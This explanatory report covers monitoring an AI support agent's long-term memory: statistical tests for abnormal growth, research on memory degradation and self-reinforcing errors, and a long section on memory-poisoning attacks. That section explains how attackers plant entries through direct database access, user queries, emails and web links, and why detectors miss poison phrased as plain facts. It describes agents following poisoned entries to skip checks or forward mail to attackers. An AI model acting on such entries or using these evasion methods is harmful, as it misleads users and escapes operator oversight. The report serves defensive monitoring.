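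A rule on net growth over a whole day works much better. Net growth is W − D, and on a normal day it averages zero. To see how much it varies, suppose that daily writes have a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 60. Deletions repeat the writes of 30 days earlier, so they also have a standard deviation of 60. If the two vary independently, their variances add up, and net growth has a standard deviation of

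√(60² + 60²) ≈ 85

On the first night without deletions, net growth is about 1,000, or nearly 12 standard deviations above normal. AWS suggests a warning at two standard deviations and a critical alert at three.

The table compares the possible rules. The shop measures the store each night, just after the job should have run. The statistical rules use a limit of three standard deviations.

| Rule | Normal | First night of the fault | When the alarm goes off |
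|---|---|---|---|
| Store doubles in an hour | Up 0.14% an hour by day | The same | Never |
| Twice the normal hourly growth | 42 entries an hour by day | The same | Never |
| Unusual store size | 30,000, give or take about 990 | 31,000 | First or second night |
| Unusual net daily growth | 0, give or take 255 | 1,000 | First night |
| Unusual number of deletions | 1,000, give or take 180 | 0 | First night |
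| Entry older than 30 days | None | About 1,000 | First night |

The deletion count is the most useful of these because it also helps the engineer know where to look. Billing alerts, which AWS recommends as a backstop for gradual increases, would be the least useful because the fault adds only about six megabytes a day.

Real traffic would make the net-growth rule a little harder to apply. If the shop is quieter at weekends, net growth would dip every Saturday even without a fault, because the entries expiring that day were written 30 days earlier, on a busier Thursday. The shop could set a separate normal range for each weekday, or change the lifetime to 28 days so that entries expire on the same weekday they were written.

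### Slower leaks

Now suppose the job still runs but skips one entry in twenty. The store then gains an average of 50 entries a day, which is only 0.6 of a standard deviation. The age check would find the skipped entries the next day, but many stores set no fixed lifetime for entries, and their operators have only the counts. Ordinary variation would push the daily growth past a limit of 255 on only about one day in 125, so the alarm would take around four months.

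AWS acknowledges that steady growth rarely sets off a threshold alarm, and recommends calculating the growth rate over a longer window. The simplest slope test averages net growth over many days. Random variation partly cancels out, so the average over n days has a standard deviation of 85/√n. After 26 days this is about 17, so an average growth of 50 a day is three standard deviations from zero. Engineers often fit a straight line to the store's size instead, but the usual formula for the line's uncertainty assumes that the measurements are independent. Each night's store contains nearly all of the previous night's entries, so the formula makes random drifts look like real trends.

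A cumulative-sum test (CUSUM) doesn't need a fixed window. Factories have long used it to notice small changes in a production process, and ISO's *Control charts*, an international standard, covers its use for counts and rates. JMP's *Cumulative Sum Control Charts*, from a maker of statistics software, explains the advantage. A chart that judges each measurement separately can detect a sudden shift of two or three standard deviations, but it is ineffective for a shift of one. CUSUM adds up small excesses until they become conspicuous:

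C(t) = max(0, C(t−1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) is the day's net growth, and k is an allowance that the test subtracts every day so that harmless variation doesn't build up. A common choice for k is half of the shift that the operator wants to detect, so the shop would use 25. The sum can't fall below zero, and the alarm goes off when it passes a limit h. Five days of the leak might look like this:

| Day | Net growth x | Sum C |
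|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 85 |
| 2 | −40 | 20 |
| 3 | 95 | 90 |
| 4 | 60 | 125 |
| 5 | 20 | 120 |

None of these days is unusual, but the sum rises by about 25 a day on average. With h set at 600, the sum would pass the limit after a little over three weeks, when the leak had added about 1,200 entries. By a standard approximation, this test would give about one false alarm every two years, roughly the same as the daily limit of 255 that needed four months. Operators can compare tests in this way using the average run length, which JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts* defines as the average number of measurements a chart takes to give a signal. A lower h would find the leak sooner but cause more false alarms.

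An alternative is an exponentially weighted moving average, which JMP's *CUSUM and EWMA Control Charts* describes as a share λ of the newest measurement plus a share 1 − λ of the previous average. With λ at 0.2, today's growth counts for 20%, yesterday's for 16%, and each earlier day's for less. This average also detects small shifts, and engineers may find it easier to read because it is still measured in entries per day.

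All these tests depend on how much growth the operator treats as normal. AWS recommends software that learns a normal range from past data and adapts it to trends, but that range may also adapt to a slow leak. The shop can avoid this problem because its expiry rule fixes expected net growth at zero, regardless of past data. An operator without an expiry rule has to estimate expected growth, for instance from the number of sessions and the usual number of writes in each, and test the difference between actual and expected growth.

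## What does memory growth indicate when there is no attacker?

A growth test can show that a store is larger than it should be, but not that the agent is working any worse. An entry affects the agent's work only when the software retrieves it and puts it in a prompt. The entry may then be wrong or out of date, or may take the place of one that the agent needed. A store can therefore double in size without doing harm, and retrieved entries can make an agent fail even if the store hasn't grown.

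### Four kinds of ageing

In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) use "aging" to mean the loss of reliability that can follow deployment even if the model never changes. Their benchmark, AgingBench, generates long series of sessions containing known facts and tests the agent on those facts at set points. They ran it more than 400 times, for 50 to 200 sessions each, on ten memory systems and six models. Accuracy tended to fall as the sessions accumulated, which they attribute to four mechanisms.

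Compression ageing is the loss of detail when software summarises or rewrites memories. The software has to select what to keep before anyone knows what later sessions will need. The support agent might condense a long complaint to "Customer 4471 had a faulty kettle" and drop the batch number, which matters if the manufacturer later recalls that batch. AgingBench measures the share of facts that have disappeared from memory by the last checkpoint.

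In interference ageing, a fact is still in memory, but similar entries make it harder to retrieve. If customer 4471 has complained about three kettles, a search for one may return entries about the other two. Interference ageing is measured by the drop in accuracy on facts that are still in memory.

Revision ageing occurs when a value changes and the agent answers with the old one. *Attention Is Not Retention* (Zahn, Beton and Chana, 2026) describes two related problems. Models word the same fact differently at different times, such as "likes Python" and "prefers Python", which makes later lookups unreliable. Corrections also don't always replace the old value, and the share that did so cleanly ranged from 0 to 100% across the leading models tested. AgingBench counts the revised values for which the agent gives an outdated answer. It also tests values that the agent has to work out from the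 whole history, such as how many times a budget has changed. Accuracy on these collapsed as updates accumulated, even when the model had the full history in its context, so a better memory store wouldn't have solved the problem.

Maintenance ageing results from an operator's action, such as replacing the model that maintains the memory. AgingBench compares each run that includes such a change with a paired run that doesn't. After the model was replaced, facts were missing from memories that a model rewrites, while stores that the software only searches were nearly unaffected.

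Zhu and colleagues link compression and interference to accumulation, and the other two mechanisms to particular events. But even compression may not show up as growth, because a summary that drops details shrinks the store.

### Copying past mistakes

The facts in AgingBench are true when the agent first stores them, but real agents also store their mistakes. Suppose the support agent refunds a kettle that it should have replaced, and its software saves the session as an example. When a similar complaint arrives, the software retrieves the example and the model copies the refund. If the software saves that session too, the store has two bad examples, and a later search is more likely to find one. Xiong, Lin and colleagues call this error propagation in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025).

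The researchers tested three agents that ran on GPT-4o-mini. One answered questions about health records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on internet-connected devices. Each agent's memory started with 100 or 180 examples, and the agent retrieved one to four of them for each new task. They compared four rules for adding finished tasks to memory: add none, add all, add those that a language model approved, or add those that passed a comparison with the known answer. The last rule stood in for a careful human reviewer. The table gives each agent's success rate, with the final number of entries in brackets.

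| Rule for adding | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% (100) | 40.5% (180) | 60.3% (100) |
| All | 13.0% (2,411) | 32.5% (2,125) | 60.0% (1,300) |
| Approved by a model | 31.4% (1,881) | 37.0% (1,161) | 60.7% (1,083) |
| Checked against the answer | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |

Adding everything to memory produced the largest store and the worst results for all three agents, although the difference was negligible for network attacks. But size doesn't explain the results. Under the two selective rules, the driving agent's stores had almost the same number of entries, but its success rates differed by 14 points, so an operator couldn't have told which store was better from a growth chart alone.

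To test whether errors in the entries were responsible, Xiong and colleagues reran the driving agent with the same retrieved examples but replaced each stored path with the correct one. The agent did better with the corrected paths from the start under every rule. When the store accepted everything, or everything a model approved, this advantage grew as the agent worked through more tasks, as one would expect if errors were causing further errors. Under the strict rule the advantage shrank, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did better with its own examples than with the corrected ones.

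Growth can make the copying worse. The more examples a store has, the more likely a search is to find one that closely resembles the new task. The model's output also followed an example more closely when the resemblance was closer. But copying can do harm even if the store doesn't grow. When the researchers put errors into the driving agent's initial examples and added nothing afterwards, its performance still fell sharply within 500 tasks.

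They also tried deleting entries while keeping the strict rule. Removing rarely retrieved entries cut the health-record store from 1,012 entries to 302 without reducing accuracy, so most of the store had been surplus. A policy that also considered how well past tasks had gone with each entry left 248 entries and raised accuracy to 42.9%. But when a language model decided which entries had been useful, deleting the others lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%, so a shrinking store can also be a warning sign.

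GPT-4o-mini was weak at some of these tasks. The health-record agent failed most of its tasks, so storing everything filled its memory mainly with errors. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time would collect bad examples much more slowly.

### Lessons that get worse with rewriting

Stronger models can also turn correct examples into faulty lessons. Many memory systems replace the record of past sessions with short lessons, which a model writes and then revises as new sessions arrive. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory, gave the model the correct solutions, and had it update its lessons after each puzzle. By the tenth round, it solved only about 53% of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions in one pass, it still solved every puzzle. The solutions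 were the same in both cases, so the repeated rewriting must have caused the drop.

The researchers identify three ways this happens. The model may group puzzles that only look alike, drop the conditions under which a lesson applies, or fit a lesson too closely to a few examples. A dropped condition could explain the support agent's rule about refunds under £50.

In another experiment, a coding agent could inspect, revise and delete its own memory over 400 steps. With each of four recent models, accuracy rose at first and later fell 10 to 22 points from its peak. By the end, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were less accurate than they had been without memory (68% versus 78%, and 18% versus 28%). GLM 5.2 was back at its original 22%, and Claude Sonnet 5 was still eight points above where it started. An operator who tested the agent only in its first weeks might have seen only improvement.

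In the researchers' tests, agents that could keep the raw record of each puzzle were twice as accurate as agents that had to turn everything into lessons. Raw records take up more space than lessons, so faster memory growth may be a sign that an agent is working better.

An agent may relearn a bad lesson after it has been deleted. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this process error reproduction. A faulty rule influences a session, the software saves that session, and a model later derives a new rule from it that contains the same error. Suppose the shop deletes the entry that waives the order check for refunds under £50. The memory store might still have entries derived from sessions in which the agent followed the rule, and those entries would show small refunds with no call to lookup_order. A model summarising them could easily write the rule again. An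 engineer could use the shop's list of later retrievals to find those sessions and review what the agent wrote in each.

Wang and colleagues compared several kinds of memory over ten rounds of tasks, with three models and three benchmarks that simulate household chores, online shopping and science experiments. Agents that stored only past sessions had an average success rate of 53.5%, compared with 49.0% for those that stored only rules and 49.3% for those that stored both. The researchers' own design, which writes guidance for each task from past sessions and then discards that guidance, averaged 59.9%.

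The researchers also changed that design to keep the guidance for later tasks. Success rates fell by 3 to 28 points across the four settings they tried. The largest drop was for Llama-4-Scout on household chores, from 54.7% to 26.7%, slightly below the 29.3% it achieved without any memory. This is good evidence that keeping rules can do harm, but the evidence that errors lead to further errors is weaker. The researchers labelled rules as faulty based on how tasks went when agents used them. They found associations between earlier and later rules, but these can't establish that one rule caused another.

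### A store that becomes almost wholly false

*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of feedback in a much simpler setting. The store started with ten entries about a single invented fact, such as a figure for a company that doesn't exist. In the main runs, nine of the ten were false, with one digit changed. At each of 150 steps, the software retrieved eight entries at random, asked the model a plain question about the fact and added the answer to the store. It never deleted anything, and nobody else wrote to the store.

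The runs tended to end with either mostly true or almost entirely false entries. Of 15 runs with five models, eight ended with between 7% and 31% of entries false. The other seven ended with more than half false, including six with at least 94% false. The highest possible share was 99.4%, because the one true entry present at the start always remained among the final 160. In a larger set of 220 runs, 173 ended with mostly false entries.

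In two runs with the same model, a small difference led to very different outcomes. At the first step, both runs retrieved seven false entries and one true one. The model gave the true answer in one run, and the store ended up 7% false, while in the other it gave the false answer, and the store ended up 99.4% false. Both stores grew by one entry per step and ended at the same size, so no measure of size or write rate could have distinguished them.

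The experiment is weak evidence of how often this happens in practice. Few operators would start with a store that is 90% false, and most software retrieves entries by similarity rather than at random. When Chen and colleagues switched to similarity search and started with only one false entry in ten, the share of runs that became mostly false dropped by 50 percentage points. Prior knowledge also helped. With real facts and eight false entries in the prompt, models repeated the falsehood 71% of the time for the facts they had learned least well in training and 41% of the time for those they had learned best. A support agent's entries are mostly about its customers, whom the model can't have learned about in training, so prior knowledge gives it little protection.

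Two of the attempted remedies are relevant to operators. One admitted a new entry only if it agreed with the majority of existing entries. This made matters worse because it rejected corrections when most of the store was false. Agreement among entries is therefore poor evidence that they are true. The other remedy added 15 verified answers during the 150-step runs. When all 15 were added at the start, 20% of runs became mostly false, compared with 40% when they were added at the end and 47% when none were added. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, but the ranking was the same for all five models, which suggests that corrections help most when they are made early.

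### Does any statistic of the store give a warning?

Checking entries and testing agents takes work, so it would be convenient if an operator could calculate a warning from the store alone. One candidate is semantic density, the average similarity between entries. Software can compare two entries by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. For n entries with embeddings e, the density is the average over all pairs:

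ρ = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ), with the sum over i < j

The idea that density predicts failure comes from Zahn and colleagues. They studied memories that add all their facts together in one shared matrix of numbers. Each fact has a key k, used to find it, and a value v. If the keys have length 1, looking up fact j returns

vⱼ + Σ vᵢ(kᵢ · kⱼ), with the sum over all i ≠ j

The first term is the right answer, and the second is interference from every other fact. If the keys are unrelated, the products are zero, so there is no interference. With similar keys, the interference grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts times the density. At densities above 0.6, such memories failed with as few as five facts.

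Most agents instead store entries separately, which Zahn and colleagues say avoids the interference. Still, a search might be less reliable when many entries are similar, so density could plausibly rise before an ordinary agent starts to fail.

Gupta, Choudhary and Upadhyay (2026), in *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse*, tested this on 805 saved copies of memory stores that Zhang and colleagues had released from their experiments. The copies came from 154 runs and 13 memory methods. Before looking at the agents' accuracy, the researchers chose density and 13 other statistics, then checked whether each one changed before accuracy fell. Density gave no advance warning, with a median lead of zero in the seven runs where they could locate both the change in density and the fall in accuracy. The most promising statistic was the average distance from each entry to its nearest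 neighbour, which changed 50 tasks early in 18 runs. However, this result was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the false positives expected when testing so many statistics.

When decline was defined more loosely, as starting at the checkpoint just after an agent's best score, some measures of local crowding did change before it. Nearest-neighbour distance and the number of entries both changed 50 tasks before the decline, while density still had a lead of zero.

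An average over the whole store barely changes when a small group of entries become near-copies of one another. The support agent's 30,000 entries form about 450 million pairs. If 300 entries became near-copies, only about 45,000 pairs would change, or one in 10,000. Even if the similarity of those pairs rose by 0.8, the density would increase by only 0.00008. Yet the copies could fill all the search results for one kind of complaint.

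Gupta and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict whether accuracy would soon fall below the level without memory. They scored the classifiers by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random failing case above a random healthy one (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect prediction). On memory methods not seen in training, classifiers using the similarity measures scored 0.650, and those using the number of entries scored 0.663.

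Next they applied the trained classifiers to new runs of 5,000 crafting tasks. For stores with a size limit, which showed no serious decline, 57% of the predictions were false alarms. After one agent's success had dropped to zero, the classifiers detected the failure only 18% of the time.

That agent's software put its entire store into every prompt, so counting tokens would have predicted the failure. The store took up 258,952 tokens at the last checkpoint where the agent had any success and 291,064 at the next, and the model's limit was 272,000. A straight line through the first two measurements showed the store passing the limit at task 2,055, about 50 tasks earlier than it did. Size is an excellent indicator for agents that load the whole store, but the support agent's software retrieves only a few entries at a time and wouldn't fail in this way.

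Operators currently have no good reason to set an alarm on semantic density. But the study doesn't rule out that some other statistic could be useful. In its main test, it could compare timings in at most 18 runs for any statistic, and each of the long runs used a single order of tasks.

### Measuring the harm directly

The most direct way to test memory's effect is to run the same tasks with and without it. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, did this on eight sets of tasks and measured two effects separately. Gain is the share of tasks that the agent solves with memory, among those it usually fails without it. Regression is the share that it fails with memory, among those it usually solves without it. An average success rate combines the two, so memory would appear to have no effect if it helped the agent solve ten more tasks but made it fail ten others.

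A model's output varies from run to run, so some failures would occur even without memory. When the researchers reran the agent without memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it had solved in most of its earlier attempts. The failure rate on such tasks is evidence against a memory only when it exceeds 9.7%. Existing memory methods had similar or higher rates, while the researchers' own system, WikiTrace, had a rate of 4.5%. WikiTrace links each lesson to the session it came from, so the agent can check a doubtful lesson before following it.

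They then looked at 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. A language model compared each failed run with a successful one and looked for the cause.

| Cause of the failure | Cases |
|---|---|
| The agent followed a wrong entry | 70 |
| It applied a valid entry to the wrong kind of task | 41 |
| It misused a valid entry | 45 |
| It followed one entry when the store had a better one | 28 |
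| No link to any entry | 171 |

In one case, a stored rule implied that a household task was finished once an object lay beside a lit lamp. The rule contradicted the session it came from, but the agent followed it and failed. A model judged that memory entries contributed to 52% of the failures, so the figure is approximate, but it suggests that memory is not to blame for every failure that occurs while it is in use.

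The shop could run such a test on past requests. It would have to replace issue_refund, send_email and write_memory with versions that record the call but do nothing, or the test would issue real refunds. It would also need a simulated customer, as one of Lee and colleagues' benchmarks has, because the agent may ask a question that the real customer never answered. Finally, the shop would need to decide what counts as success. With its memory, the agent refunded customer 4471's toaster at once, and without it the agent would probably have offered a replacement, but the memory has done no harm if she prefers refunds.

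The sample must be fairly large. Suppose the shop picks 400 requests that its agent usually handles correctly without memory, and the agent fails 9.7% of them on a rerun. That is about 39 failures, with a standard deviation of about six. The shop would need to see 57 failures with memory, or 14%, for the excess to reach three standard deviations. A test of this size equals a fifth of a day's traffic, so the shop could run one every week or month, but the test would miss a fault that affects one customer in a hundred.

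If memory is responsible, AgingBench offers a way to find the stage at fault. It tests the agent on the same questions under three conditions. In the first, the agent works normally. In the second, a perfect search supplies the relevant entries from the agent's own store. In the third, the agent receives the original passages from past sessions. If the support agent answers 70 of 100 questions correctly in the first condition, 85 in the second and 95 in the third, the search accounts for 15 lost answers and the writing of entries for another 10. In the remaining five cases, the model had the right text and still gave a wrong answer.

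It also helps to repeat each question. Chen and colleagues tested four models on stores in which 90% of the entries were false. With a single random retrieval, the models answered 13% to 23% of the questions correctly. With eight separate retrievals, they answered 63% to 75% of the questions correctly at least once. A single wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that the store has lost the fact.

### What size, contents and performance can diagnose

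The table applies these checks to faults that the support agent might develop. The last column compares its results with and without memory.

| Fault | Size of the store | Contents of the entries | With and without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expiry job has stopped | Grows by 1,000 entries a day | Some are older than 30 days | Often no difference at first |
| The agent copies its own mistakes | Normal | Some contradict the order records | Worse with memory |
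| Summaries lose important details | Normal or smaller | Order numbers or conditions are missing | The benefit of memory shrinks |
| Old addresses outlive new ones | Slightly larger | One customer has two addresses | Worse for the affected customers |
| A model update has made the agent worse | Normal | Normal | Worse than before in both |

Memory size is a reliable sign of problems with how much is stored, such as a broken expiry job or a store that no longer fits in the prompt. It is a poor guide to the quality of entries, because good and bad stores can grow at the same rate.

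The shop can prove that a particular entry is wrong if it has something independent to compare the contents with. It can check its order database to see whether a customer bought a kettle, but an engineer would have to read the original conversation to see whether she prefers refunds. Checking 100 random entries a week would give a rough estimate of the share that are false, but would probably miss a single bad rule among 30,000 entries, even if the software retrieved that rule in every refund session. The shop should therefore also check the most frequently retrieved entries.

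Only task performance measures harm, and it does so after the harm has begun. The comparison also doesn't identify the entry responsible. The shop can look for it by rerunning a failed session several times with each retrieved entry removed in turn. For example, if the entry that waives the order check is removed, the agent should go back to calling lookup_order before it pays. This test would identify the harmful entry, but not how it got into the store.

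## Does memory poisoning show up as memory growth?

Memory poisoning usually doesn't show up as growth, because a single entry can change what an agent does. The support agent's store gains and loses 1,000 entries a day, so one more is invisible on a chart. An operator learns more from where an entry came from, how often the software retrieves it, and how the agent behaves afterwards.

### Who can write to the store

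The evidence a poisoned entry leaves depends on who plants it. An attacker with database access can insert entries directly. AgentPoison, an attack published in 2024, assumes such access, and Lin and colleagues report that it succeeded at least 80% of the time with under 0.1% of entries poisoned. The agent doesn't write these entries, so its traces don't record the writes. If the shop compares its nightly list of entries with its write records, it will find no match for the planted entries. A software crash that loses some write records would leave the same gap.

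An ordinary user has to get the agent to write the entry. In MINJA, an attack from 2025, the user adds a plausible instruction to harmless-looking questions, and the agent saves the instruction with its answer. The user then repeats the question with less and less of the instruction, until the saved text is short and hard to notice. This endangers other users only if they share a memory store, as the shop's customers do. *MemPoison* (Wang, Chen and Yang, 2026) shows that ordinary conversation can plant entries even if the software selects and rewrites what it stores, and that any member of a shared workspace can do it. The write record is complete and leads to the attacker's own session, where an investigator would find a series of nearly identical questions.

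An attacker can poison an agent's memory through a web page, email or calendar invitation, without contacting the agent directly. The agent reads the text while working for someone else and stores part of it. The write record then shows an innocent person's session, so investigators can trace the attacker only through the source field and the text the agent had read.

### Thirty entries in a store of 30,000

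At a poison rate of 0.1%, the support agent's store would contain 30 poisoned entries. Daily writes average 1,000 with a standard deviation of 60, so even if the attacker added all 30 in one day, the count would rise by only half a standard deviation. An alarm set at 1,180 writes, three standard deviations above average, would have about a 0.6% chance of going off that day, compared with 0.1% on a normal day. The attacker would have to add 180 entries in one day for the alarm to have an even chance of going off.

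An attacker who writes slowly is even harder to notice. Since entries expire after 30 days, one poisoned write a day keeps 30 poisoned entries in the store permanently. The CUSUM test for slow leaks wouldn't detect this, because it subtracts an allowance of 25 entries a day.

Many attacks need far fewer than 30 entries. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker needs only one successful write, whereas an ordinary prompt injection has to be in the context each time to work.

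The Zombie Agents attack is an exception. According to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026), it works only if the agent stores the same text hundreds of times. If the support agent stored 300 copies in a day, writes would be five standard deviations above average, which would almost certainly set off the alarm. At ten copies a day, the total would look normal, but a count of exact duplicates would reveal the attack. Torres and colleagues note that simple deduplication would defeat the attack, though the repeats would still show up in the count of attempted writes.

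Some attacks fill the context window instead of the memory store. When software compacts a long history into a memory entry, the model tends to keep claims that appear repeatedly. Dash and colleagues describe attackers who repeat a false claim across several documents, or make a text long enough to trigger compaction while the claim is still in the context. An operator might notice an unusually large tool response followed by an early compaction. The support agent's tool calls add about 500 tokens each, so a 20,000-token response would be easy to spot.

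### How often the attacks work

MINJA's inventors reported that over 95% of their attempts planted an entry and that over 70% produced the wrong result on most datasets. In January 2026, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues retested MINJA under conditions less favourable to the attacker (*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*). Their agent answered questions about health records, and the attacker claimed that one patient's records had moved to another patient's number. If the attack worked, a later question about the first patient returned the second patient's data.

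With an empty memory and two attack queries, the attack succeeded in 62% of tests with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama-3.1-8B. When the memory started with six legitimate entries, two of them about the targeted patient, success dropped to about 7% with GPT-4o-mini and to zero with Llama. The software retrieved only three entries per question, so genuine entries about the patient could displace the poisoned ones. When it retrieved ten, success rose to 38% with GPT-4o-mini and 27% with Llama. Raising the number of attack queries from two to four made no significant difference.

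How hard a memory is to poison in this way depends less on its total number of records than on how many genuine entries compete in the same search. The shop's 30,000 entries cover many customers, so an attacker who targets a customer with no entries would face little competition. This weakens Sunil and colleagues' conclusion that a health system with millions of records would be very hard to poison. The retest also used only one pair of patients.

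In June 2026, Dash and colleagues reported tests of malicious instructions in text that an agent reads from outside sources. They ran 3,240 test cases on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using the model GPT-OSS-120B. OpenClaw stored the malicious instruction in 34% of cases and HERMES in 67%. Stored instructions influenced a later session 17% of the time with OpenClaw and 65% with HERMES. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives overall success rates of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES.

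HERMES writes to memory more readily than OpenClaw and includes its memory in every session's prompt, while OpenClaw retrieves entries only when the model calls a search tool. A permissive write policy therefore makes poisoning easier, and the higher normal write rate probably makes extra entries harder to notice. In many cases, the researchers supplied the malicious text as a labelled block instead of having the agent fetch it, so real-world rates could differ.

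Torres and colleagues reported higher rates in July 2026. They sent malicious emails and calendar invitations to office assistants built on five memory systems and four models. In one scenario, an email falsely claimed that a colleague's address had changed, and the assistant later sent the user's message to the attacker. Across 16 such scenarios, the assistants stored the malicious content about 98% of the time, and it later changed their behaviour about 60% of the time. Much of the difference from OpenClaw probably comes from the write policy, since these systems tend to save something from every interaction. Each scenario used a single malicious message, which is far too little to be noticeable on a chart of memory growth.

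### Reports from outside the laboratory

Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Each button's link contains a prompt as a parameter in the web address. Clicking the button is meant to make the visitor's AI assistant remember something that favours the company. Microsoft calls this AI Recommendation Poisoning. According to Search Engine Journal's *Microsoft: 'Summarize With AI' Buttons Used To Poison AI Recommendations*, Microsoft's researchers found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries.

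This is good evidence that businesses are attempting memory poisoning for ordinary commercial reasons. However, a count of prompts can't show how many assistants stored the instructions or changed their recommendations. Dash and colleagues also cite security researchers' reports of incidents involving Google's Gemini and Amazon Bedrock.

A successful click might add only one short entry to one person's memory. It might not lead to unusual tool calls either, since the assistant would just recommend the company more often. The most useful evidence would be a record that the prompt came from a link rather than the user's keyboard.

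### Signals that don't depend on volume

The shop could start by monitoring writes that derive from untrusted content. Dash and colleagues recommend tracking where each entry came from, so that software can quarantine entries from untrusted sources or give them less weight. But nearly all the support agent's entries derive from customers' messages, so alerting on every such write would produce about 1,000 alerts a day.

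The alert becomes practical if it also depends on whom the entry affects. An entry about customer 4471 from her own session is normal, but an entry from that session that sets a rule for all refunds or changes another customer's address is not. If the shop found ten such entries a day, an employee could read them all. The software would need a model or a set of rules to decide whom an entry affects, and would sometimes get it wrong.

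Retrieval counts are another signal, because a poisoned entry has no effect until the software retrieves it. Suppose the support agent's software retrieves five entries per session, or 10,000 a day, and the average entry is retrieved once every three days. To influence all 200 refund sessions in a day, an attacker needs the poisoned entry to be retrieved 200 times, which is 600 times the average. Harmless entries, such as a note about a postal strike, can also be retrieved often, so the shop should treat a high count as a reason to read the entry, not as proof of an attack.

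Watching for high retrieval counts misses targeted attacks. In the health-record test, the poisoned entry mattered only when somebody asked about one particular patient, so its retrieval count could have been very low. A high count can even protect a poisoned entry. Lin and colleagues warn that keeping the most frequently used entries may preserve malicious ones and discard legitimate ones.

The third signal is a new entry followed by a new kind of action. Suppose the support agent normally skips lookup_order in 1% of refund sessions. It then retrieves a new entry in 20 refund sessions and skips the lookup in 15 of them. Chance can't plausibly explain this, so the shop should read the entry and open the session in which it was written.

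Smaller differences need more care because the shop would be testing many entries at once. At a normal rate of 1%, two or more skipped lookups in 20 sessions would occur by chance about 1.7% of the time, so testing 1,000 harmless entries would produce about 17 false alarms. Requiring at least four skipped lookups would reduce the chance of a false alarm to about one in 23,000 per entry.

The comparison should include the arguments of tool calls. In one of Torres and colleagues' attacks, a memory entry contained an instruction to copy an outside address on all client emails. The agent still called the usual email tool, so a record of tool names alone would have looked normal. A new entry that precedes a new action may still be an honest mistake rather than an attack, like the overgeneralised exception for refunds under £50.

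### Content filters and trust scores

An operator could instead check whether the text looks malicious. Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection detectors on poisoning attempts and on 2,997 harmless examples.

| Detector | Attacks flagged | Harmless examples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 67.7% | 1.0% |
| CommandSans | 52.3% | 45.0% |
| PIGuard | 38.3% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 23.0% | 53.3% |

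PromptArmor did best overall, but it would still miss about a third of attacks. If the shop checked 2,000 sessions a day and the same rates applied, it would also get about 20 false alarms a day. Detection depended heavily on wording. PromptArmor flagged 84% of attacks with recognisable signs, such as a command to remember something, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary facts or past experiences. Retraining or adapting the detectors for memory poisoning helped little.

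Torres and colleagues found an even larger gap. Their version of PromptArmor, which used GPT-5.4-mini, flagged 85% of attack messages phrased as direct orders but only 6% of those phrased as false facts or polite requests. A false change of address looks like a real one, so a filter that checks only the message has little information to tell them apart.

Sunil and colleagues gave each candidate entry a trust score from 0 to 1, based on checks on the generated code, its relevance to the question and the correctness of the answer. Only entries that scored high enough entered the memory, and their scores declined with age. They ran 101 attack queries against two versions of the agent, each of which used the same model for its work and its scoring.

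With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidate entries, including harmless ones, and none scored above 0.4. With Gemini-2.0-Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates and gave each accepted entry a perfect score of 1.0. Of the accepted entries, 54 were poisoned. The rejected entries scored between 0.28 and 0.40, so any threshold between 0.4 and 1.0 would have accepted the same entries. A later check at retrieval, with a threshold of 0.5, wouldn't have removed any of the 54 poisoned entries.

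The scoring failed even though it could compare answers with the known correct ones, which a shop wouldn't have. However, the 54 entries contained the word "Knowledge:", which was on the keyword list of the researchers' own input filter, so part of the failure may be due to this particular implementation. The result is still a reason not to treat a model's confidence as evidence that an entry is safe.

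Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, tested the calibration problem more directly. A model rated how malicious each memory item looked on a scale from 0 to 100, and Louck varied the score at which the system blocked an item. The attacks disguised their origin.

| Blocking threshold | Legitimate actions allowed, out of 27 | Attacks that succeeded, out of 81 |
|---|---|---|
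| 0 | None | None |
| 5 | 9 | 3 |
| 20 | 23 | 15 |
| 50 | 24 | 18 |
| 75 | All 27 | 21 |
| 100 | All 27 | 45 |

No setting stopped every attack without also blocking every legitimate action. The judge therefore can't guarantee protection, but it could still be useful for alerts. A threshold of 75 cut successful attacks by about half without blocking any of the 27 legitimate actions. With so few legitimate actions, though, the true rate of false blocks could be as high as about 10%.

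Adding an entry's source to the score helps only if the formula gives it enough weight. In one of Torres and colleagues' defences, a model rates the type of entry t, from 0 for a fact to 1 for an instruction, and how identifiable its origin is o, from 0 for unknown to 1 for the user. The software then calculates a vulnerability score:

V = t × (1 − o)

The software rejects an entry if V is 0.6 or more, or if the entry doesn't seem useful enough. An instruction from an untrusted email has a t of 1 and an o of 0.2, so V is 0.8 and the software rejects it. But contact information has a t of only 0.1, so a false change of address in the same email would have a V of 0.08, and the software would accept it if the model considered it useful. In tests with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, this defence let in 70% or more of the malicious entries.

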